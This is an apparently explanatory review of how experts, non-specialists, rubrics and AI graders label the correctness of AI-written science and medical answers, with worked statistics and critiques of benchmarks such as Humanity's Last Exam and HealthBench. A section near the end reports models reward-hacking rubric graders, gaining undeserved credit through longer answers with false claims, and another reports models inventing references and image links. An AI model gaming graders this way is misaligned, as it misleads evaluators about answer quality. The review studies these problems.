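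| Raters | Definitions | Both found an error | Alpha, error or not | Alpha, how serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 300, all fields | 54.0% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Medical students | 174, medicine | 58.6% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Physicists | 42, physics | 92.9% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

People with training in the field agreed more often about whether a definition was wrong, as one would expect if they were checking it against shared knowledge. But the comparison is uneven because the psychology students' figures cover all 300 definitions, so some of the difference could come from the definitions rather than the raters. The physics result is also fragile because the two physicists disagreed about only one definition, and a second disagreement would have lowered their alpha to about 0.65 or 0.5, depending on the definition. The study also had no independent gold label for checking whether the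 experts were right.

More worryingly, the psychology students' labels changed the original study's ranking of the three AI systems that had written the definitions. In 2022, both raters had found errors in 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. For the two psychology students, who labelled the same definitions, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The system that had looked by far the most accurate now looked slightly the worst, so a developer choosing between the systems would have chosen differently with each pair of raters.

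The study doesn't show whether experts would have restored the original ranking, but the experts' comments suggest that they applied a stricter standard as well as more knowledge. One medical student said that medical information should be complete and very precise, and all the raters found incomplete definitions hard to grade. Replacing non-specialists with experts can therefore change what counts as an error, so the instructions need to specify whether omissions count.

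Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work by Fangyuan Xu and colleagues (2023) and Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues (2024) as evidence that answers that match general human preferences may not meet experts' expectations. According to Bologna and colleagues, one earlier study found that experts agreed with an AI judge on the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time, while Szymanski's team found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health.

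Some developers have hired specialists to write preference labels at scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, of which 4,918 concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The STEM annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject. Three to five people independently labelled each pair of answers, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not use AI.

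Agreement on the STEM comparisons was high, at 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.896 on the general comparisons, which had lower requirements for annotators, so these figures aren't evidence that specialists agree more. The comparison is inconclusive anyway, because Wang and colleagues calculated agreement after removing much of the disagreement. They kept only the three closest labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

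Suppose five specialists rate a pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and their ratings are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, and records that the second answer is better. The other two specialists preferred the first answer, and one of them may have been the only person to notice an error. If specialists disagree about a scientific answer, a project should find out why before it treats the minority ratings as noise.

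Annotators could also say that neither answer was valid, and Wang and colleagues removed every pair that even one annotator marked this way. This makes sense for a dataset about preferences, but in science, both answers are probably wrong in many of those pairs. A project meant to assess correctness should keep these pairs and label each answer separately.

Reward models trained on the dataset beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two standard tests. But the dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covered harder questions, so the improvement can't be credited to the specialists alone. The missing experiment is to train a second reward model on labels for the same STEM pairs from people without degrees, then compare the two models.

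### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, studied how experts' judgments change as their expertise gets closer to the exact topic. Their raters judged long reports that AI research systems had written to answer computer science questions. Four of the five raters had a PhD and one a master's degree. Four specialized in computer science and one in mathematics.

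In the first part of the study, raters read three reports on a randomly assigned question and ranked them, with ties allowed. Two raters ranked each set, and the researchers turned the rankings into 600 comparisons between pairs of reports. The two raters agreed on 55.0% of these comparisons. Someone choosing at random among the first report, the second and a tie would agree with a rater about a third of the time.

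Many of the disagreements were mild, with one rater calling a tie and the other picking a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases count as half an agreement. That can't be quite right, because even if every disagreement were of this kind, half credit would raise agreement only from 55.0% to 77.5%. The 82.9% would fit if each such case counted as a full agreement, which would mean that the raters picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons. Either way, they picked opposite winners much less often than the 55% agreement rate suggests.

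Agreement also depended on which systems the raters compared. It was 73.1% for the two systems that differed most in quality and 55.3% for two of the best systems. Raters therefore can't be judged by agreement alone, because even careful raters will disagree more when the answers are nearly equal.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports on four qualities:

- coverage, the share of the necessary points that the report includes
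- relevance, the share of its paragraphs that address the question
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany

The judge's average score matched a human rater's choice of winner 51.6% of the time, about as often as the human raters agreed with each other.

The researchers then compared near-experts with deep experts. Four of the five raters served as near-experts, each judging reports on five existing questions they had chosen in or close to their own area. All five served as deep experts, judging reports on questions they had written themselves. In both cases they rated each quality separately before ranking the reports. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the AI judge's on the same quality.

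| What the raters judged | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which report they preferred | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |

The AI judge agreed more closely with near-experts than with deep experts on overall preference and on whether citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that current AI judges can stand in for a near-expert but cannot yet reproduce a deep expert's assessment. They suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how well a source should support a claim.

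The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The first row compares 60 pairs of reports with 75, and with so few pairs, an eight-point difference could easily be chance. The two groups of questions also differed in ways other than the raters' knowledge. The result for relevance was the opposite, with the AI judge closer to the deep experts.

A follow-up shows more directly how near-experts and deep experts differ. The researchers took 151 passages on whose relevance the AI judge and an expert disagreed, and showed the expert the AI's reasoning where it was available. Both groups insisted on their own verdict about equally often, 15% to 17% of the time. When they didn't, near-experts were more likely to switch to the AI's verdict, while deep experts were more likely to call the matter subjective, a statistically significant difference. Near-experts may have learned something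 from the AI, or they may have given way because they were less sure. There is no way to tell without a gold label, so a project that lets experts see an AI's reasoning should include some answers with established verdicts.

An expert's overall preference is useful for ranking systems across many questions, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is complete, relevant or well supported, which is a further reason to ask about each quality separately. In the study, near-experts who rated coverage directly matched the AI's coverage score 58.3% of the time, but their overall preferences matched it only 25.0% of the time, which is below chance. They evidently preferred reports for reasons other than coverage, and those reasons varied. One rater's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on citations.

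### Whole answers or single sentences

When experts rate correctness separately, they can judge a whole answer at once or one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues compared these approaches using 100 questions from real patients, each answered once by a physician, once by GPT-4 and once by Meta's Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer, sometimes rating it as a whole and sometimes rating up to six of its sentences one at a time, with the rest of the answer in view.

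The raters judged whether the text was correct and relevant, and whether it communicated risks. The table shows their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

An expert can use what they know to check whether a sentence about a drug's dose is correct. But they have to consider the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant, and notice what the answer leaves out to judge whether it warns of the risks. Agreement about risks was low, and it fell to 0.27 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer.

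The 0.90 for correctness is less impressive than it looks. The physicians rated about 97% of sentences correct, averaging over the three sources. Two people who marked 97% of sentences correct at random, and the rest incorrect, would agree 94% of the time. The agreement measure in this study assumes that chance agreement between three options is one third, so their score would be

$$\frac{0.94 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.91$$

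Agreement here is high mostly because raters thought so few sentences were wrong. To learn whether judging sentence by sentence helps experts catch errors, a project would need to include sentences already known to be wrong.

The stronger argument for rating each sentence separately comes from the answers written by physicians. When whole answers were rated, the physicians' scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, well below GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. When individual sentences were rated, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, above GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The physicians' answers were shorter and offered less elaboration, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters treated length and style as signs of correctness. If so, these medically trained raters made an error that non-specialists also make.

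Judging every sampled sentence took about 460 seconds per answer, nearly twice the 239 seconds for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences gave results close to those from rating six, and took about as long as rating the whole answer. Sampling is reasonable for estimating a model's average accuracy but risky for labelling an individual answer, because the sample may leave out the one sentence that is wrong.

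An answer can also be wrong when every sentence in it is true, as with the three cited sentences about the noncompetitive inhibitor. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss errors that lie between sentences. An expert should therefore judge whether each claim is correct, then judge separately whether the conclusion follows, and check the whole answer for relevance and missing warnings.

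### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Experts also write the official answers that projects use to score models and other raters. The best-documented problems with these answers are in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard questions. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions, and the organizers kept only those that leading AI models had failed to answer correctly.

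FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, used its own software and outside experts to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions and found about half of the answers supported and another 20% open to interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

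One disputed question was how long a single-dose glass ampoule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to single-dose vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used at once. A set of slides online could easily mislead a rater into confirming the official answer and marking a better one wrong.

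Another question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and does not appear in published estimates of the Earth's noble gases. Chemistry alone cannot fully settle this dispute, because it is partly about what the question means.

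Two features of the test help to explain the errors. First, reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also notes this in outline. Second, questions were kept only if models failed them. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 5% of the official answers wrong, and a model answers 80% of the questions correctly. The model fails 190 of the 950 questions with a correct official answer. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 with a wrong official answer, because it would have to make the same mistake as the expert to pass. The organizers would keep about 240 questions, and about 50 of these, or 21%, would have a wrong official answer.

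The same thing will happen in any labelling project that collects "hard" examples by finding where a model and an expert disagree. As the model gets better, the expert will be wrong in a larger share of those examples.

Scale AI, which ran the test with the Center for AI Safety, responded by offering rewards to people who reported major errors. Phan and colleagues later had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions again, and reported disagreement with about 18% of the answers. They noted that the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. They argued that this level of disagreement is normal for difficult expert material, because physicians often disagree about complex cases.

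That is a fair point about medicine, but a weaker defence of the test, because its reviewers were told to accept only questions with one objectively correct answer. If a fifth of the experts' reviews end in disagreement, those questions are either wrong or too imprecise to have a single answer. The same reviews gave both the 18% and the 25% figures, depending on how many experts had to object, so anyone who reports an error rate for an answer key should state which threshold they used.

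*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger audit that covered all 2,500 questions. It combined reviews by outside specialists, repeated attempts by several AI models, and a final decision by the team's own experts. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution or the wording of the question, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong official answers.

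One computer science question concerned a fast method of generating text, in which one model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. The task was to say how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 100%, which is what the theory implies. The expert who wrote the original answer was right about a subtle hardware effect, but the question was about the method itself.

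The problems with official answers differed by field. Among the questions that failed the first check, auditors judged 38% of the answers in biology and medicine incorrect. They were undecided more often in physics, where they marked about two-thirds of the answers uncertain. A project that budgets only for correcting mistakes will be unprepared for a field where auditors can't reach a clear verdict on most of the doubtful answers.

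Correcting the answer key raised the models' scores. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Across the whole test, models gained roughly 8 to 12 points in the published results, though their ranking stayed the same. Some of the gain may be circular, because the auditors used the models' own answers to help decide which questions to examine. A project that looks for errors only where a model disagrees with the key will miss those that the expert and the model share, so it should also review a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

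### Disagreement over facts and over what matters

When two experts label an answer differently, the people running the project need to find out why before deciding what to do. Suppose two biochemists read the correct answer to the enzyme question, that Vmax and Km both fall threefold. One rates it highly, and the other rates it low because it doesn't show the calculation. They agree about the enzyme, so using a third biochemist to break the tie would only show whether that person wants the calculation included.

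The studies above suggest that experts agree more about whether something is wrong than about how much the error matters. The medical students and physicists agreed fairly well on which definitions contained errors, but much less on how serious the errors were. The physicians agreed about correctness but not about whether an answer said enough about risks. Each computer scientist seemed to have their own idea of what makes a report good.

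To tell a factual dispute from a difference in preference, the project can ask each expert which claim they dispute and what evidence would change their mind. If one expert says that Km falls and the other says that it stays the same, a textbook or a calculation can settle the question, and the project should correct the wrong label. If both accept every claim and still rate the answer differently, neither label needs correcting. The project can then decide how much weight to give brevity or completeness, write this into the instructions, and record any remaining differences instead of averaging them.

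Experts sometimes disagree because the question is unclear or incomplete. If they ask for different missing information, or each would be right under a different reading, it is best to rewrite or remove the question. Every science also has open questions, on which two well-informed people can read the same papers and reach opposite conclusions. Raters should judge an answer to such a question by whether it describes the dispute accurately, and should mark down a confident answer for either side.

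Like other raters, experts should give their first verdicts independently, because otherwise a senior or talkative colleague may decide the label. Independent verdicts can be very useful when experts have different specialisms. If each of eight chemists were right 73.3% of the time and their errors were independent, at least five would choose the labelled answer on about 86% of questions. The actual figure was 94%, and the labelled answer received the most votes on 99.7%. That pattern makes sense if each chemist's weak areas were covered by another chemist who knew them well. A panel of eight people from the same research group might not do nearly as well.

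### When the model knows more than the available experts

GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on the 600 questions that the chemists answered, which was above their average. Newer models will outperform the available experts on many more topics. Experts are still useful, but projects should use them differently because of this.

The published counts show that the experienced chemist was more accurate than GPT-5.4 inside his area and less accurate outside it. Inside his area, he correctly answered 90 questions that GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered 10 that he missed. Outside it, those counts were 10 and 120. Using his answers inside his area and the model's outside it would give 90% accuracy overall, compared with 71.7% for him alone and 76.7% for the model alone. The true benefit is probably smaller, because these figures come from one person who marked the boundary of his own area. A project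 can still easily apply the principle by asking experts to mark whether each question is in their area before they see any answer, and letting them overrule the model only when it is.

When a model is very accurate, an expert's rejections are worth checking because many of them may be mistaken. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and an expert judges any answer correctly 90% of the time. The expert rejects 45 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 95 of the right ones, so about two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes. Suppose a second expert with the same accuracy then independently reviews only the 140 rejected answers. They will uphold about 41 of the correct rejections and 10 of the mistaken ones, so about four in five of the upheld rejections will be correct.

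The second expert should not know that the first rejected the answer. Neither expert should see the model's defence of the answer before recording a verdict, because an AI's draft can anchor even specialists, as some of the climate experts reported. After that first verdict, the model's reasoning can be very useful, since an expert may be able to check an argument step by step even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

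A project can also choose questions whose answers don't depend on the rater's ability. The labels can come from published papers that the raters haven't seen, as in ChemExplain. They can also come from recent experimental results or an expert's own unpublished measurements, provided the model had no access to them either. The project can then measure how often its experts and its model are wrong on the same questions. A paper's explanation of a result can be mistaken, so measurements make more reliable gold labels than interpretations.

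If an answer includes a calculation, a program or a proof, the project should use software to check that part and have the expert check the assumptions behind it. For the enzyme question, a program can confirm that 1 + 2 equals 3 and that both quantities fall threefold, but an expert still has to confirm that the inhibitor is uncompetitive.

There will still be some answers that no available expert can judge and no test can check. A project should label these "not judged" and report how many there are. If it leaves them out without saying so, its accuracy figures will cover only the questions its experts could understand.

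## Having experts write the grading criteria

An expert's verdict on an answer covers only that answer. A new model writes different answers, which the expert then has to judge as well. A project can instead ask the expert to write a rubric, a list of grading criteria that state what a correct answer to a particular question must contain. A non-specialist or an AI model can then apply the rubric to any number of answers. If a rubric takes an hour to write and an expert needs ten minutes to judge an answer, the rubric saves expert time from the seventh answer onwards.

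*PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written rubrics for professional questions, sets out rules that would suit most projects. Each criterion should be correct, test exactly one thing, and be clear enough that most readers would agree on whether it is true of an answer. Experts give each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for errors.

### A rubric for the enzyme question

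A biochemist might write the four criteria below for the question about an inhibitor that binds only the enzyme–substrate complex. The last two columns show the grades for the correct answer and the wrong one.

| Criterion | Points | "Vmax and Km both fall threefold" | "Vmax falls threefold, Km is unchanged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that Vmax falls to a third | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States that Km falls to a third | 5 | 5 | 0 |
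| Identifies the inhibition as uncompetitive | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| States that Km stays the same or rises | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 10 available | 8 | −2 |

Someone who has never heard of Km could fill in these columns, because they only need to see that "falls threefold" and "falls to a third" mean the same thing. They have no reason to look anything up and find a page that might mislead them.

The correct answer loses two points for not naming the type of inhibition. This omission makes it less complete, but not less correct. To label correctness, a project should therefore ignore the total and check whether an answer meets the first two criteria and avoids the error in the fourth.

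For a short question like this one, the expert may not need to write a full rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had inexpensive AI models grade answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Agreement between the graders was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with only the official answer, where 1 means they are interchangeable. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.63 and average scores rose by about 7% of full marks. With the full rubric, more expensive models graded no more reliably than cheap ones.

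Lin's graders were all models, so the experiment doesn't show how well human non-specialists would do. Exam questions also have settled answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai law exam. The examiners and models agreed where the scoring rules prescribed the answer. Where the rules did not prescribe one, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models gave scores in or near the majority's range. A project that relied on the models' agreement would have missed the experts' disagreement.

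### HealthBench

The best-known set of expert-written rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

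GPT-4.1, an AI model, decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't score well by marking everything as met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a result of 0.709, where 1 is perfect. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, while physicians scored 0.681 against each other (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026).

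The AI therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians' judgements also covered only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so they are weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

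Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing unusually strict or lenient ones would hardly help. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but did not rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. Rewriting unclear questions is therefore a better use of a project's time than replacing physicians, although it would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

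HealthBench scores also combine accuracy with completeness. When Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Someone who saw only the overall figure could overestimate how much of the text was wrong.

### CLINB: turning preferences into rubrics

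HealthBench's physicians wrote their criteria directly. Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *CLINB*, derived theirs from preference labels. The project brought together Google DeepMind and climate scientists, and used questions that people had asked a climate chatbot. Three groups took part:

- 40 experts, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in relevant fields
- 17 volunteers who had trained to run public workshops on climate change
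- six senior scientists, most of whom had held leading roles in major climate reports

The experts and volunteers first edited answers drafted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, producing at least three for each question. The model added its own answer and one that merged the others. Experts and volunteers then compared answers in pairs and marked the ways each was better, which gave 8,654 preferences. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the answers and preferences to draft a rubric for each question, and the senior scientists revised it. Each rubric listed the points to look for and common mistakes, and described what an answer needed for each grade.

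The raters' reasons mattered more than their votes. On a question about the climate model CESM1, the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the model's atmospheric component. Counting votes would have rewarded that answer, but some raters had pointed out the error, and the rubric made technical accuracy a separate criterion.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the rubrics to compare answers from six AI models and the best human-edited answers. The experts judged 1,976 of the comparisons between the top five sources. The senior scientists rejudged a sample of 72 comparisons on which the experts and the AI grader disagreed. The table gives each source's Elo score, a rating that rises as the source wins comparisons. The AI grader's scores also include comparisons with two weaker models, so the order within each column matters more than the numbers.

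| Source of answer | AI grader | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Human-edited | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

The experts ranked GPT-5 last, while the AI grader ranked it first and the senior scientists ranked it second. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the experts favoured a familiar style. The experts had already edited and compared many answers that Gemini had helped to write, whereas GPT-5's answers were terser and used more mathematics.

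Familiarity may be part of the explanation, but some of the disagreement may also have been about what makes an answer good rather than which answer had the better science. In their separate ratings, the experts scored the human-edited answers lowest for knowledge and highest for images, and GPT-5's answers lowest for images, whereas the senior scientists considered images secondary.

The senior scientists' support for the AI grader is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Their scores come from only 72 comparisons and have margins of error of more than 100 points. The scientists had revised the rubrics that the grader used, so their judgements were not fully independent of the grader's. A better test would be to have experts who had never worked with Gemini's answers judge the same pairs.

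The models showed impressive knowledge, but they had no web search, and 10% to 25% of their references did not exist. When the researchers required images, the models invented 50% to 80% of the image links. The researchers told the AI grader which links were valid and instructed it to penalize unsupported claims. When they removed those instructions, o3 rose from third place to first, although about a quarter of its links were invented. A climate science rubric therefore needs a separate check of the citations.

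The volunteers sometimes produced better answers than the experts. When experts compared the edited answers, the volunteers' answers had an Elo score of 1048 and the experts' own had 1013, which means the volunteers' answers would win about 55% of comparisons. The volunteers had searched more, made more annotations and added more evidence.

However, nine of the 17 had PhDs and ten had written or co-written a scientific paper, so they were not typical non-specialist raters. They were also worse at judging than at writing, because their preferences separated good answers from weaker ones less clearly than the experts' did. A project could ask people like these to research and draft answers, and leave the judging to experts.

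### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, in place of a reward model's predictions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated the reward for an answer as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. They phrased errors as things to avoid, so every weight was positive. If the last criterion in the enzyme rubric became "does not state that Km stays the same or rises", worth 5 points, the correct answer would earn 13/15, or 0.87, and the wrong one 3/15, or 0.20. Training would then make answers like the first more likely.

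Gunjal and colleagues used AI-written rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, based on reference answers, to train a small model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Training worked best when the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score, rather than when scores for each criterion were added up. Compared with training on scores given without a rubric, this method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA's Diamond subset. GPQA is the more demanding test because its questions are multiple-choice, so learning to satisfy rubrics doesn't in itself raise a model's score.

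A further experiment compared ways of guiding the grader, using HealthBench questions for both training and testing:

| What guided the grader during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

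Physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics an AI wrote from a good answer. An expert might therefore save time by writing or approving one answer, having a model turn it into criteria, and then checking those criteria.

Later work has extended the method. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project in which combining rubric scores with automatically checkable answers worked better than using either alone. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria for following instructions raised a small model's score on held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten versions, so the true gain is probably smaller.

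But a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading AI models judge whether the trained model deserved credit for the criteria it had newly been marked as meeting. With the weak grader, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

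Even the strong grader didn't solve the problem. On medical questions, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The decline was smaller in science. Because these judges were also AI models, a test with human experts would be more convincing.

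The rubrics help to explain the result. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A model could therefore score higher by writing longer answers with more claims, even if some were false.

### How rubrics fail

A missing criterion is hard to notice because the score looks normal. Suppose an answer to the enzyme question correctly says that Vmax and Km fall threefold, then adds that the inhibitor works best when substrate is scarce. The added claim is false and could mislead a chemist, but the answer still earns 8 points because no criterion covers it.

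Projects can look for gaps in a rubric by planting errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error at a time into AI answers and graded both versions. The most common result was an identical score. On HealthBench, the original scored higher only about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, when chance would give 50%. Clinicians who reviewed a sample said in 80% of their reviews that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, because a rubric's author can't list every wrong number in advance.

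Searching for evidence on each claim caught about 78% of the errors in a sample where the rubric scores had tied. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those flags were right. As another safeguard, experts can compare some pairs of answers without the rubric. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a test in which such comparisons ordered answers by quality better than rubric scores did. If experts keep preferring the lower-scoring answer, the rubric is probably missing something.

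Rubrics can also give credit for mentioning a term. If the biochemist had written "discusses the effect on Km" instead of "states that Km falls to a third", the wrong answer would have earned those five points. Even when a criterion is precise, graders can give credit to an answer that doesn't meet it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion, and in 21% it was only on the right topic. An expert or a stronger model can detect this problem by regrading a sample of the credited criteria and checking how many should be rejected. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of credited criteria that are rejected during training, and uses a random part of the rubric at each step to make the full rubric harder to exploit.

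Undeserved credit does more harm when a rubric's weights are badly chosen. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria, as judged by a panel of AI-simulated experts. To check for this, a project can take a perfect answer, make it fail one essential criterion, and see how much its score drops. If the altered answer still scores well, meeting that criterion should be a condition for passing rather than just adding points to the total.

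An error in a rubric affects every answer graded with it. If the biochemist confused the two types of inhibitor and wrote "states that Km is unchanged", every careful grader would mark the correct answer wrong, and their agreement would make the labels look reliable. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used an AI model and manual checks to compare the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with medical guidelines. It found that 28 criteria contradicted the guidelines and another 67 had no basis in them. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports mistakes in three of 45 expert-written rubrics.

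Small error rates add up in long rubrics. If each criterion has a 3% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, 31% of rubrics with 12 criteria will contain at least one mistake. A common sign of a mistake is a criterion that otherwise excellent answers keep failing. A second expert can catch some mistakes by answering the question before seeing the rubric, and citing a source for each criterion would make this check quicker. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not linking its criteria to medical evidence.

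Finally, a rubric based on one model's answers may not help much in judging another's. When Huebscher and colleagues removed the question-specific rubrics from the AI grader's instructions, the top four models stayed in the same order. Only the lower ranks changed, with the human-edited answers falling to last. The rubrics came mostly from answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had helped to write, so they described the strengths and faults of those answers better than they described those of stronger models' answers.

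A team can repeat this test whenever it adopts a new model. If the grader makes the same choices with and without the rubric, the rubric adds little. Experts should then read a sample of the new model's answers and write criteria for the mistakes they find.

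## Combining cheap and expert labels on a budget

Rubrics make an expert's time go further, but non-specialists still cost much less per label. A simple way to get more from them is to ask several people about each answer and take the majority verdict. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.90$$

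In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were also right about 75% of the time, but voting raised accuracy by only 5.5 points, about a third of the gain the formula predicts.

### Why voting disappoints

The formula assumes that a rater has the same 75% chance of being right on every item. In practice, some answers are easy to judge and others mislead most people. If each rater is right only 40% of the time on a misleading item, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

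Raters in the 200-answer pilot described earlier showed this pattern. They approved 90% of the correct answers but rejected only 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows what would happen if more people with those error rates voted on each answer, assuming all wrong answers are equally misleading.

| Raters per answer | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
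| 1 | 90% | 40% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 82% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 15% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 75% |

A majority vote of five raters is about five percentage points more accurate than a single rater, a gain similar to the one in Jain's study. The whole gain comes from accepting correct answers that a single rater would have rejected by mistake, and the false positive rate rises from 60% to 68%. With enough raters, the majority approves every answer, and accuracy falls to what it would be if all answers were accepted without review.

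Mistakes that many raters make on the same item are shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured their effect with a formula from survey statistics. If k raters vote and the average correlation between their errors is φ, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. In the pilot example, φ is about 0.27, so five raters are worth 2.4 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than 1/0.27, or 3.7.

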